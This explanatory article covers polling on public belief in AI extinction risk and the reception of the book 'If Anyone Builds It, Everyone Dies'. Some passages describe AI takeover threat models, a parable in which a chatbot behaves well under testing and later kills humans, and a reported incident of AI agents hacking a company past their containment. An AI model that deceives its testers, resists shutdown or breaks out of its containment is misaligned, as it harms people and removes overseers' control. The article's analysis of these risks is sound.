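# Public perception of AI existential risk and how a single book or event shapes it

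## What is the claim that AI could end humanity, and how is belief in it measured?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued about it for more than a decade, but the wider public mostly took up the question after 2022. Pollsters now ask people how likely such a catastrophe is and how much it worries them. Commentators have credited a 2025 book and a researcher's resignation in September 2026, among other events, with changing people's answers. These claims are hard to check, partly because pollsters measure several different things as "AI risk", and partly because few kinds of study can show that a particular book or event changed anyone's mind.

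### The claim and the main reply to it

AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give such a system the goals its makers intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem. If a system became far more capable than people and pursued something people do not want, it could gather power, resist being switched off, and kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that without better alignment he expects "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence, and that most people could then die (quoted by Axios in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

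Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), distinguishes loss of control from misuse, in which people use powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen. Misuse doesn't require a machine with goals of its own. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 recorded that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

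The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest sceptical reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They grant that AI capabilities may keep growing indefinitely, but deny that capability alone gives a system power. They argue that organisations let a system make consequential decisions only after it has done well at lesser ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally and ignored traffic laws or stole, people would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. A harder case is a system that behaves well in tests but misbehaves once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem. They say developers can inspect the system's internals and use other AI to look for deception, with ordinary safeguards such as access limits and automatic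 cut-offs as a backup.

The two sides disagree about whether those safeguards would hold against something cleverer than the people who run them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will meaningfully outdo people who use AI themselves, while people who expect superintelligence think it will get past the inspectors. The essay was published before OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun, a Turing Award winner, as calling the enclosures meant to contain the agents "leaky and horribly designed" and reports his view that such incidents are preventable. He may be right, and one hack is far from extinction, but the sceptical case depends on operators building good enclosures, which a leading company failed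 to do in this case.

Other critics object mainly to the attention the claim receives. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, and argues that AI is already doing harm and that the constant focus on extinction has made matters worse.

### How the claim reached the public

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines that surpass us. That October Elon Musk warned that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*), and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). In January 2015 both men signed a far milder open letter, the Future of Life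 Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which called for research on how to gain AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". ChatGPT, released in November 2022, let ordinary people try a capable system for themselves, and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* linked the warnings of 2023 to its rise. A letter calling for a pause in AI development followed in March 2023, and a one-sentence statement on extinction in May. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. A year later, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that spread around the world.

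The two documents of 2023 differ more than news coverage suggested. The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The letter listed propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization" among the risks, so the institute's count of 31,810 signatures is weak evidence of how many signatories feared extinction in particular.

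The May document, known as the Statement on AI Risk, is only about extinction. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote in a preamble that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion". It proposed no remedy, so both people who wanted to ban superintelligence and people who were building it could sign.

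Polls that use the sentence as a question are imprecise in the same way. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose work includes advocacy, wrote of "growing public sentiment" and cited one poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatens humanity's future. A single poll cannot show growth, and people can believe in a threat without worrying about it or wanting politicians to deal with it first.

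### What pollsters measure

Five measures turn up again and again, and journalists often treat them as one:

- Unprompted awareness means naming AI as a possible cause of extinction when the question does not mention AI.
- Perceived probability is the chance a respondent gives to an AI catastrophe.
- Concern is how worried respondents say they are, whatever probability they give.
- Agreement that the risk should be a global priority is a yes-or-no or agree-disagree answer to the wording of the 2023 statement.
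- Salience is how high the issue ranks among the problems a person thinks important.

Suppose that a pollster reaches a 47-year-old nurse in Ohio. She is invented, but her answers are perfectly possible.

| Measure | Question | The nurse's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted awareness | What could cause human extinction? | Nuclear war, a pandemic |
| Perceived probability | What is the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100? | 15% |
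| Concern | How worried are you that AI could end humanity? | Not very worried |
| Global priority | Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war? | Strongly agree |
| Salience | What are the most important problems facing the country? | Rent, hospital staffing, crime |

A campaigner could truthfully count her among the people who want the world to make preventing extinction from AI a priority, and an industry lobbyist could truthfully count her among those who are not very worried. Her answers are consistent, because a 15% chance spread over most of a century can feel remote, and she did not think of AI until somebody mentioned it. She can also agree that something should be "a" priority without saying what should give way, whereas the salience question makes her weigh AI against concerns such as her rent. Many polls in this field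 come from organisations that campaign on AI risk, and most cover only the United States, so it helps to read the question before the percentage.

Perceived probability is probably the hardest of the five to interpret, although it looks the most exact. People in the field call their estimate p(doom). Axios lists figures as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton's is 10 to 20%, though he has said that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". The estimates vary partly because "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society to others.

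Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic complaint is that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of past cases nor a model to work from. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. Michael Vermeer, who studies emerging technologies at the research organisation RAND, calls such forecasts "prophecies" in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), although he and his colleagues accepted that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out".

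Members of the public have still less to go on, and they may not hear the experts' figures as the experts mean them. Axios explained that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but to everyone else it sounds like an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before take-off. A respondent who repeats the 10% to a pollster could mean either. Some people also answer 50% when they mean they have no idea. Averages can also mislead. If nine people answer 1% and the tenth answers 91%, the mean is 10% but the median (the middle answer) is 1%. Reporting only the mean would make this group look far more alarmed than nearly everyone in it is.

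### How a book or a news story could change the answers

Researchers who study media effects distinguish agenda-setting from persuasion. In agenda-setting, coverage makes people think of an issue more readily and rank it as more important, even if their opinion of it doesn't change. A pollster would expect to see this in measures of unprompted awareness and salience. Persuasion changes the belief itself, as when a reader finishes an article and raises their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 20%.

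Framing is how a message defines a problem, its cause and its remedy. Coxon's statement that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" uses a group-blame frame, which presents the danger as the fault of an identifiable group. The 2023 statement, which lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, comes closer to a shared-problem frame, in which all parties face a threat together. LeCun's references to leaky enclosures frame the incidents of 2026 as bad engineering, which makes better engineering the natural remedy. Two people who accept the same facts and the same probability can still want quite different responses, depending on which frame they have adopted.

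One message can do all three at once. The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, writes that Coxon's claims were "nothing new" and wonders why they had such an impact. He suggests that they may have been a final straw for people already uneasy about AI, and complains that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. If he is right that the content was old, attention and trust in an insider are likelier explanations than a new argument. But an argument that is old to a science writer may be new to most people who read it that week, and commentary alone cannot establish which process was at work.

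### Which studies can show cause

Any poll result has a margin of error, the range by which chance in drawing the sample could have shifted it. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives a certain answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and a share near one half, the margin is about 3 percentage points. The margin on the difference between two such polls is larger, about 4.4 points, so a rise from 48% to 51% is weak evidence that anything changed. The formula covers only chance in sampling, and surveying more people does not correct the bias from a slanted question.

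Most evidence on trends comes from repeated cross-sections, in which pollsters ask the same question of a new sample at each date. Pollsters can see how much opinion has changed overall, but not which people changed their minds. They also can't easily tell why opinion changed, because anything that happened between the two dates could have caused it.

In a pre/post design, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after they see a message or attend an event. This shows how each person's answers change, and few outside influences are likely to affect those answers during a one-hour talk. However, respondents may give the answer they think the researcher or speaker wants, which is called a demand effect. An audience that has just heard an hour of argument for one conclusion can easily guess what that answer is. Self-selection can also bias the results, because people choose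 whether to attend, read or respond. People who choose to attend a talk about extinction may be easier to persuade than those who don't, or they may already have made up their minds.

A randomised experiment is the only one of these designs that can establish cause by itself. Researchers randomly assign people to see the message or something else, so the groups are alike on average at the start, and a later difference can be attributed to the message if it is too large to be explained by chance. Demand effects can still occur if the purpose of the message is obvious. The setting is also artificial, because participants have agreed to take a survey, usually see the text only once, and answer questions minutes later. Outside the survey, many of them would have scrolled past the message, or heard it from a friend and then watched someone rebut it on television.

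## How many people think AI could end humanity, and how has that changed since 2022?

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI might threaten human survival. The highest recent figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, in which 73% of adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Some of them may have been thinking of people misusing AI rather than AI escaping human control. When the pollsters asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

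Two weeks earlier, the news outlet Politico and the London firm Public First had asked 2,064 adults online about the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. 48% thought AI was "good enough" and wanted developers to pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits.

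YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports that 53% of them thought it very or somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity". In a survey that ended on 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 45% were very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

In date order, the four polls found 53%, 45%, 63% and 73%, but their questions differ so much that the figures are almost useless as a trend. None of the polls comes from a group that campaigns on AI risk, though all of them cover only the United States.

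### How the question shapes the answer

Quinnipiac and YouGov both asked about concern, but their results are 28 points apart. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" survival, which respondents only had to find possible and unpleasant to be concerned. YouGov asked about the end of the human race, a much bigger event, since people might survive a threat. YouGov also offered a "not sure" option, which 18% chose, whereas only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Without that option, some of the 18% would presumably have leaned towards concern. Part of the gap may be a real rise in concern, because the incidents and warnings of summer 2026 fell between the two polls. A survey would have to include both questions to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of those events.

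Politico's 63% includes people who answered "moderate". Without them the figure is 37%, and only 17% answered "almost certain". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary of the result: "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". But people who think the risk is small also think AI could destroy humanity, and people who think the risk is moderate may not expect it to happen. So 63% probably understates the share who think extinction is possible and overstates the share who expect it.

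The Yahoo figure has a different weakness. YouGov gave respondents a series of statements about the future and asked how likely each was. While 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. Those last two shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both statements likely. They may have tended to agree with whatever statement came up, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. Or they may have taken "somewhat likely" to mean "it could happen", which can apply to two futures that exclude each other. Either way, the poll doesn't show that 53% of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity.

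Poll answers depend a great deal on whether the question sets a deadline. In April 2023, YouGov asked how likely various things were to end the human race, without a time limit, and 44% rated AI at least somewhat likely to do it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults that month and did set time limits. It estimated that 22% of the population thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. Public opinion can't have changed that much in a few weeks, though the polls also used different answer scales, which may explain part of the gap. In the early summer of 2026, The Argument, an American magazine, found that about a quarter of voters thought extinction from AI likely, roughly half the share in the Yahoo poll.

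Rethink Priorities also tested whether people were hiding their fears to avoid seeming irrational. It asked respondents to guess what share of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who thought so themselves. The gap could reflect slight under-reporting, or people could just be bad at guessing what others think.

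Even fewer people pick AI when they have to choose among several dangers. When Rethink Priorities asked respondents to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a list, only 4% picked AI, fewer than picked nuclear war (42%), a pandemic (8%) or asteroids. In the same month, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending humanity. Both polls are from early 2023, so they are weak evidence of opinion now.

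Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents may use "concerned" to report how probable they think an outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. When it asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, 72% worried only a little or not at all. The wording of a question can also affect the answers. In a poll that April, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race ending before it mentioned any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then named possible causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, and a quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. Anyone worried about nuclear weapons ending humanity must also be worried about humanity ending, so naming a cause evidently creates some of the concern.

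Changes in a poll's wording or earlier questions sometimes make little difference. In April 2023, YouGov put its AI question to 20,810 adults after asking them about superhuman AI and a pause, then to 1,000 adult citizens without those earlier questions. Both times, 46% were concerned. YouGov also randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the supporters' warning, and 60% with the warning and a reply from critics.

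The answers a poll offers affect its results more than the arguments do. Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing development, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Perhaps many who chose a pause in Politico's poll would have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

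### Unprompted awareness has risen steeply

The Existential Risk Observatory has repeated the same survey question since 2022. It is a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risk, so it has an interest in the result. It asks roughly 300 Americans to list the three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts anyone who writes AI, robots or computers as aware. "Technology" on its own doesn't count. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that awareness rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

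The samples are small, so it is worth checking how much of this could be luck. The standard error of a difference between two random samples measures how much that difference typically varies by chance. For the last two surveys it is

√(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 percentage points. The 10-point rise is therefore about 2.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred pairs of surveys. The size of the rise is much less certain: the 95% range runs from about 3 to 17 points. Over the whole period the rise from 7% to 34% is nearly nine standard errors, whereas the step from 12% to 15% is only about one and could easily be noise.

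The Observatory also provides weaker evidence that awareness is rising faster than before. Awareness rose by 9 points in the 20 months to December 2025 (0.45 points a month) and by 10 points in the next eight months (1.25 points a month). The difference between those rates may well be real, but at only about 1.4 standard errors, it is too small for these surveys to establish.

These calculations assume a random sample, but the Observatory recruits its participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid online studies. They probably come across AI more than the average American does. If that difference stayed constant, it would raise every reading but leave the trend roughly intact. If the people on Prolific have changed since 2022, some of the trend could reflect that change rather than a shift in national opinion.

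Other surveys suggest that the level, at least, is too high. In August 2025 YouGov (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three possible causes of extinction from a list, and 16% picked robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war. Four months later, 24% of the Observatory's participants named AI without a list. A list would normally raise AI's share, and in Britain it seems to have done so. Rethink Priorities put an open question to 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024, weighted the answers to match the population, and estimated that 9% would name AI. The year before, YouGov had found about 17% in Britain with a list. The American comparison is imperfect, because opinion may have moved between August and December 2025, and because YouGov's respondents picked only about two causes each. Still, 34% is probably an overestimate for the United States as a whole. The Observatory doesn't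 consider the number very meaningful on its own.

"Aware" is also an imprecise label for what the question measures. Readers of Existential Risk Observatory's December 2025 post objected that a person can know the argument about AI and still rank three other dangers above it. The Observatory replied that few people have three other serious extinction worries. The British survey gives some reason to doubt this, since 1,302 of its 1,452 respondents named exactly three causes, though they may not have taken all three seriously.

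### Concern fell before it recovered

YouGov's polling on concern about AI ending the human race shows a different trend. In April 2023, 46% of respondents were concerned, and YouGov (2023) found 43% that November. The share had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov (2025) then found that it rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025. The table compares these results with the Observatory's.

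| Date | Named AI unprompted | Very or somewhat concerned when asked |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 46% |
| November 2023 | | 43% |
| April 2024 | 15% | |
| November–December 2024 | | 36% |
| March 2025 | | 37% |
| June 2025 | | 43% |
| December 2025 | 24% | |
| March–April 2026 | | 45% |
| August 2026 | 34% | |

Each YouGov survey has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, so a difference between two of them is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds about 5 or 6 points. The fall to 36% and the return to 45% are both larger than that, but the difference between 46% and 45% is not. The share who were very concerned was 18% in both the second April 2023 poll and the poll three years later. So in spring 2026, after three years of warnings and a bestselling book on the subject, the share of Americans who said they were concerned about AI ending humanity was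 no higher than in spring 2023.

YouGov first asked the question just after the pause letter of March 2023, when AI was prominent in the news, so a survey from the previous summer might have found less concern. Even so, the two series fit together reasonably well. Unprompted awareness had a lot of room to grow because so few people had thought of AI on their own. Concern began high because the question supplied the idea, which was already familiar from films. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a Minnesota truck driver who, in October 2026, still explained the danger to a reporter by referring to *Terminator*. High initial concern and growing awareness are roughly what we would expect from agenda-setting without much persuasion, but the two series use different samples, so this is only an interpretation.

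General opinion of AI has followed a similar path. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The figure was 53% in September, so it hardly changed over a summer of alarming news.

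Young adults seem to have become more negative about AI since 2023 but less concerned that it will end humanity. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, connect young people's growing concern with worry about jobs. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. In spring 2026, the figures were 43% for the younger group and 44% for the older. Each group contains only a few hundred people, but a 17-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Young people who expect AI to take their jobs can be hostile to it without thinking much about extinction.

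There is less evidence from outside the United States, and most of it shows how many people hold a view, not how that number has changed. YouGov's *English-speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* gave people a list of possible causes of human extinction. Depending on the country, 9% to 16% put AI or robots among the three most likely, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported in September 2026, after that month's warnings, that worry was growing in Britain too, but worry about AI's impact covers far more than extinction. The British open question from 2024 would be a good baseline if someone repeated it.

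### Is the fear becoming partisan?

In 2023, conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried that year. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Liberals went from 3 points below conservatives to 17 points above them, and nearly all the change was among liberals. If each survey had included only 300 people from each group, the margin of error on this 20-point shift would be about 11 points.

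Politico's poll from the same month looks less divided. At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity was the answer of 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who had voted for Donald Trump. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks this down further. In both camps 17% chose "almost certain", and the shares choosing "moderate" were 29% and 27%. Nearly all the difference lies in the "significant" category, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. (Those categories add up to 72% and 61%, so the published figures don't match exactly.)

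The two polls conflict less than they appear to. Harris and Trump voters include many moderates, while people who call themselves liberal or conservative are closer to the ends of the political spectrum, so the gap should be wider by ideology than by vote. A "moderate risk" is also a low threshold, and when most people on both sides meet it, the total doesn't show differences in how strongly they feel.

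Timing may matter as well. In YouGov's survey of March and April 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about AI ending humanity. Each group had a little over 300 people, which puts the margin of error on the difference at nearly 8 points, so the difference was not statistically significant. Independents were the least concerned, at 38%. Either the gap opened over the summer, or it already existed between liberals and conservatives but didn't appear in the results by party. Telling which would require the spring figures by ideology.

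Some measures even make Republicans look more worried about AI than Democrats. When Rethink Priorities asked in 2023 for the single most likely cause of extinction, 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI. In YouGov's August 2025 list, the figures were 18% and 12%. But Democrats had less room for AI on their lists because 56% of them picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. In the British survey, voters for Reform, a right-wing party, also tended to be the most likely to name AI. Rethink Priorities suggested that they might have had an answer to spare because so few of them named climate change. Questions that limit people to one or three answers are therefore a poor way to compare parties.

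On AI in general, the parties have moved apart more clearly. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reproduces findings by the Pew Research Center, which had found Republicans more concerned than Democrats since 2021. In June 2025 the parties were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that on 18–21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In October the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times. These questions differ, and "risks" can mean lost jobs or polluted water as well as extinction. But all three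 pollsters found Democrats either catching up with Republicans or well ahead of them in concern, so the shift is unlikely to be a quirk of one survey.

Attitudes to President Trump probably play some part. He opposes slowing AI down and has dismissed warnings about existential risk, and 67% of adults in the October poll disapproved of his handling of AI. A liberal who says she is very worried may partly be expressing her opinion of him. None of these polls can test that idea, and it doesn't explain why conservatives haven't come to share Trump's lack of concern. Their figure in YouGov's series changed by one point in three years.

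Voters divide more sharply over what to do. In Politico's poll, Harris voters favored a pause over continued development by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44% to 40%. Politicians don't divide neatly by party either. In September, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon headlined the same Washington event on AI, Common Dreams reported. About 8 in 10 adults in the October poll, including most people in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few thought either party had an advantage in dealing with AI.

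## What did the public hear when If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies was published?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the United States on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Soares is its president. Clara Collier recounts in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, that Yudkowsky first meant to build superintelligence but soon came to see it as a danger. MIRI worked mainly on technical research until about 2022, then turned to campaigning. It called the book its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI" in a 2025 newsletter also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares wrote in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that the book is about 60,000 words long and aimed at a broad audience.

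The book's argument starts with how companies make AI. Engineers train a modern system until it scores well on the tasks they set, rather than writing its goals into it, and nobody can predict in detail what goals it will end up with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it gave people hunger, lust and a taste for status, and many of them now use contraception. In one of the book's parables, a company trains a chatbot called Mink to keep users talking. Once Mink is superintelligent, it prefers artificial conversation partners and kills the humans it no longer needs. The company's tests didn't reveal the danger because Mink, while it was weaker, behaved well to keep its makers happy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humanity gets only one attempt, because the first system powerful enough to expose the mistake would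 also be powerful enough to stop anyone correcting it.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to halt AI progress. Inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips, and governments would ban research into training powerful systems with fewer chips. Collier reports that it would be illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, while companies use tens of thousands to train a leading model. As a last resort, the treaty's members would bomb a rogue state's data centres, even if that state threatened nuclear war. They expect the halt to last for decades.

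The authors mean the title literally, writing "We do not mean that as hyperbole" in a passage that MIRI (2025) reprinted in a fundraising appeal. The same passage includes two points that someone who saw only the cover would have missed. The authors limit the claim to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and current understanding, and they add that "the situation is not hopeless".

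### Blunt or moderate?

Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, once asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than groups with better connections. MIRI answered "moral clarity". By Alexander's account, most people in AI safety put the chance of catastrophe at something like 5, 15 or 30%, and his own estimate is below 25%. People in this camp want to keep AI companies honest, support the more responsible ones, study how AI systems form goals, and decide on stronger measures when the danger is clearer. He puts MIRI's estimate at around 95 to 99%, and says MIRI considers this plan as inadequate as wearing a hard hat against an asteroid.

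Both sides say what they believe, and both think their own message is more persuasive. Moderates want to stay on good terms with academics, companies and officials, and some campaigners worry that talk of extinction repels people. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious, focus-grouped language and might rise up against AI if somebody made the case plainly.

Alexander sees an obstacle for both. People hear many warnings that would change everything if true, such as those about falling sperm counts or dying insects. They can't investigate them all, so they mostly shrug and wait for firmer evidence. He thinks this habit spared the world some terrible overreactions to overpopulation, but also left the United States unprepared for COVID. If he is right, certainty alone won't help MIRI much, because the people who predicted mass famine from overpopulation were certain too. A persuasive book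 would have to explain why AI should be an exception.

He still thinks the blunt approach has some chance of working. He writes that most Americans with an opinion of AI already disliked it, so the right book might turn diffuse hostility into a demand to stop. He also admits that he doubted Yudkowsky's earlier Harry Potter fan fiction, which went on to draw many talented students into AI safety. But recruiting a few hundred gifted readers is a different task from persuading a national electorate.

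Collier rejects the assumption that anything drawing attention to AI risk is welcome. She argues that the chip limits follow from specific beliefs about how superintelligence will arrive, and that if those beliefs are wrong, the policy loses its justification. Mainstream safety organisations think the limits are unworkable and would wreck the world economy. She thinks a reader fully persuaded by the book might dismiss research that could help.

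The launch couldn't show whether the book's approach persuades more people than a moderate one, because no moderate book came out in the same week with the same budget for comparison. Finding out would take a randomised experiment.

### Endorsements, interviews and sales

Alexander also considers the view that a book is "a ritual object used to power a media blitz". MIRI's campaign fits that description fairly well. On publication day, MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* listed a *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky, an interview on the newspaper's podcast *Hard Fork*, a piece in the news outlet Semafor, an edited excerpt in *The Atlantic*, and an appearance by Soares on Steve Bannon's podcast *War Room*. Interviews with the science communicator Hank Green, Ezra Klein and Sam Harris followed. MIRI says these appearances received millions of views. Views are not a count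 of people, since one enthusiast can watch several interviews and a brief click may count as a view.

An unusually wide range of people endorsed the book, including Whoopi Goldberg, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Bannon. Some endorsed it without saying that everyone would die. Yoshua Bengio wrote that the book outlines "a thought-provoking scenario", and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, recommended it for understanding why many people consider superintelligence uniquely risky. A shopper who saw Bengio's name on a book with that title could easily have thought he agreed with more of it than he had said.

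*IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for print and e-book nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction. The post adds that much of the community had "tried really hard" to make this happen. MIRI had offered online events to people who preordered, told supporters that preorders and first-week sales count together towards bestseller status, and suggested buying a few copies as Christmas gifts. The ranking therefore partly reflects support from people who already agreed with the book.

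Sales data suggest a modest number of print readers. In the week of publication, the book wasn't in Publishers Weekly's (2025) list of the ten bestselling hardcover nonfiction titles, which used data from the sales tracker BookScan. The ninth title, a David McCullough collection, sold at most 9,217 copies that week, judging by the totals in Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) a week later. By then *If Anyone Builds It* was outside the top 25, and the 25th title had sold 3,694 copies that week. So BookScan probably recorded fewer than 13,000 hardcover sales in the first two weeks, or about one copy for every 20,000 American adults. This estimate excludes e-books, audiobooks, British sales and all later sales. MIRI acknowledged that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned.

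### What a reader of one review would have learned

Far more people will have heard about the book through an article or a clip than will have read it, and what they learned depended heavily on which one they saw.

In a *Guardian* review of the book, Shariatmadari (2025) countered the authors' examples of ignored dangers with failed predictions of disaster, including Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He then warned that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right, and that everyone has a motive to disbelieve this message. Readers also learned that the authors don't represent a scientific consensus, and why neither this nor Yudkowsky's record refutes them.

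Adam Becker was much harsher in *The Atlantic*. According to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, he called the book "tendentious and rambling" and said its authors were sincere but "just wrong" and had no scientific case for their claims. *The Atlantic* had also printed the excerpt, so its readers could have come away with opposite impressions depending on which piece they read. In *The Spectator*, a British magazine, Paul Wood told readers that humanity could still end the "suicide race" if enough people understood the danger.

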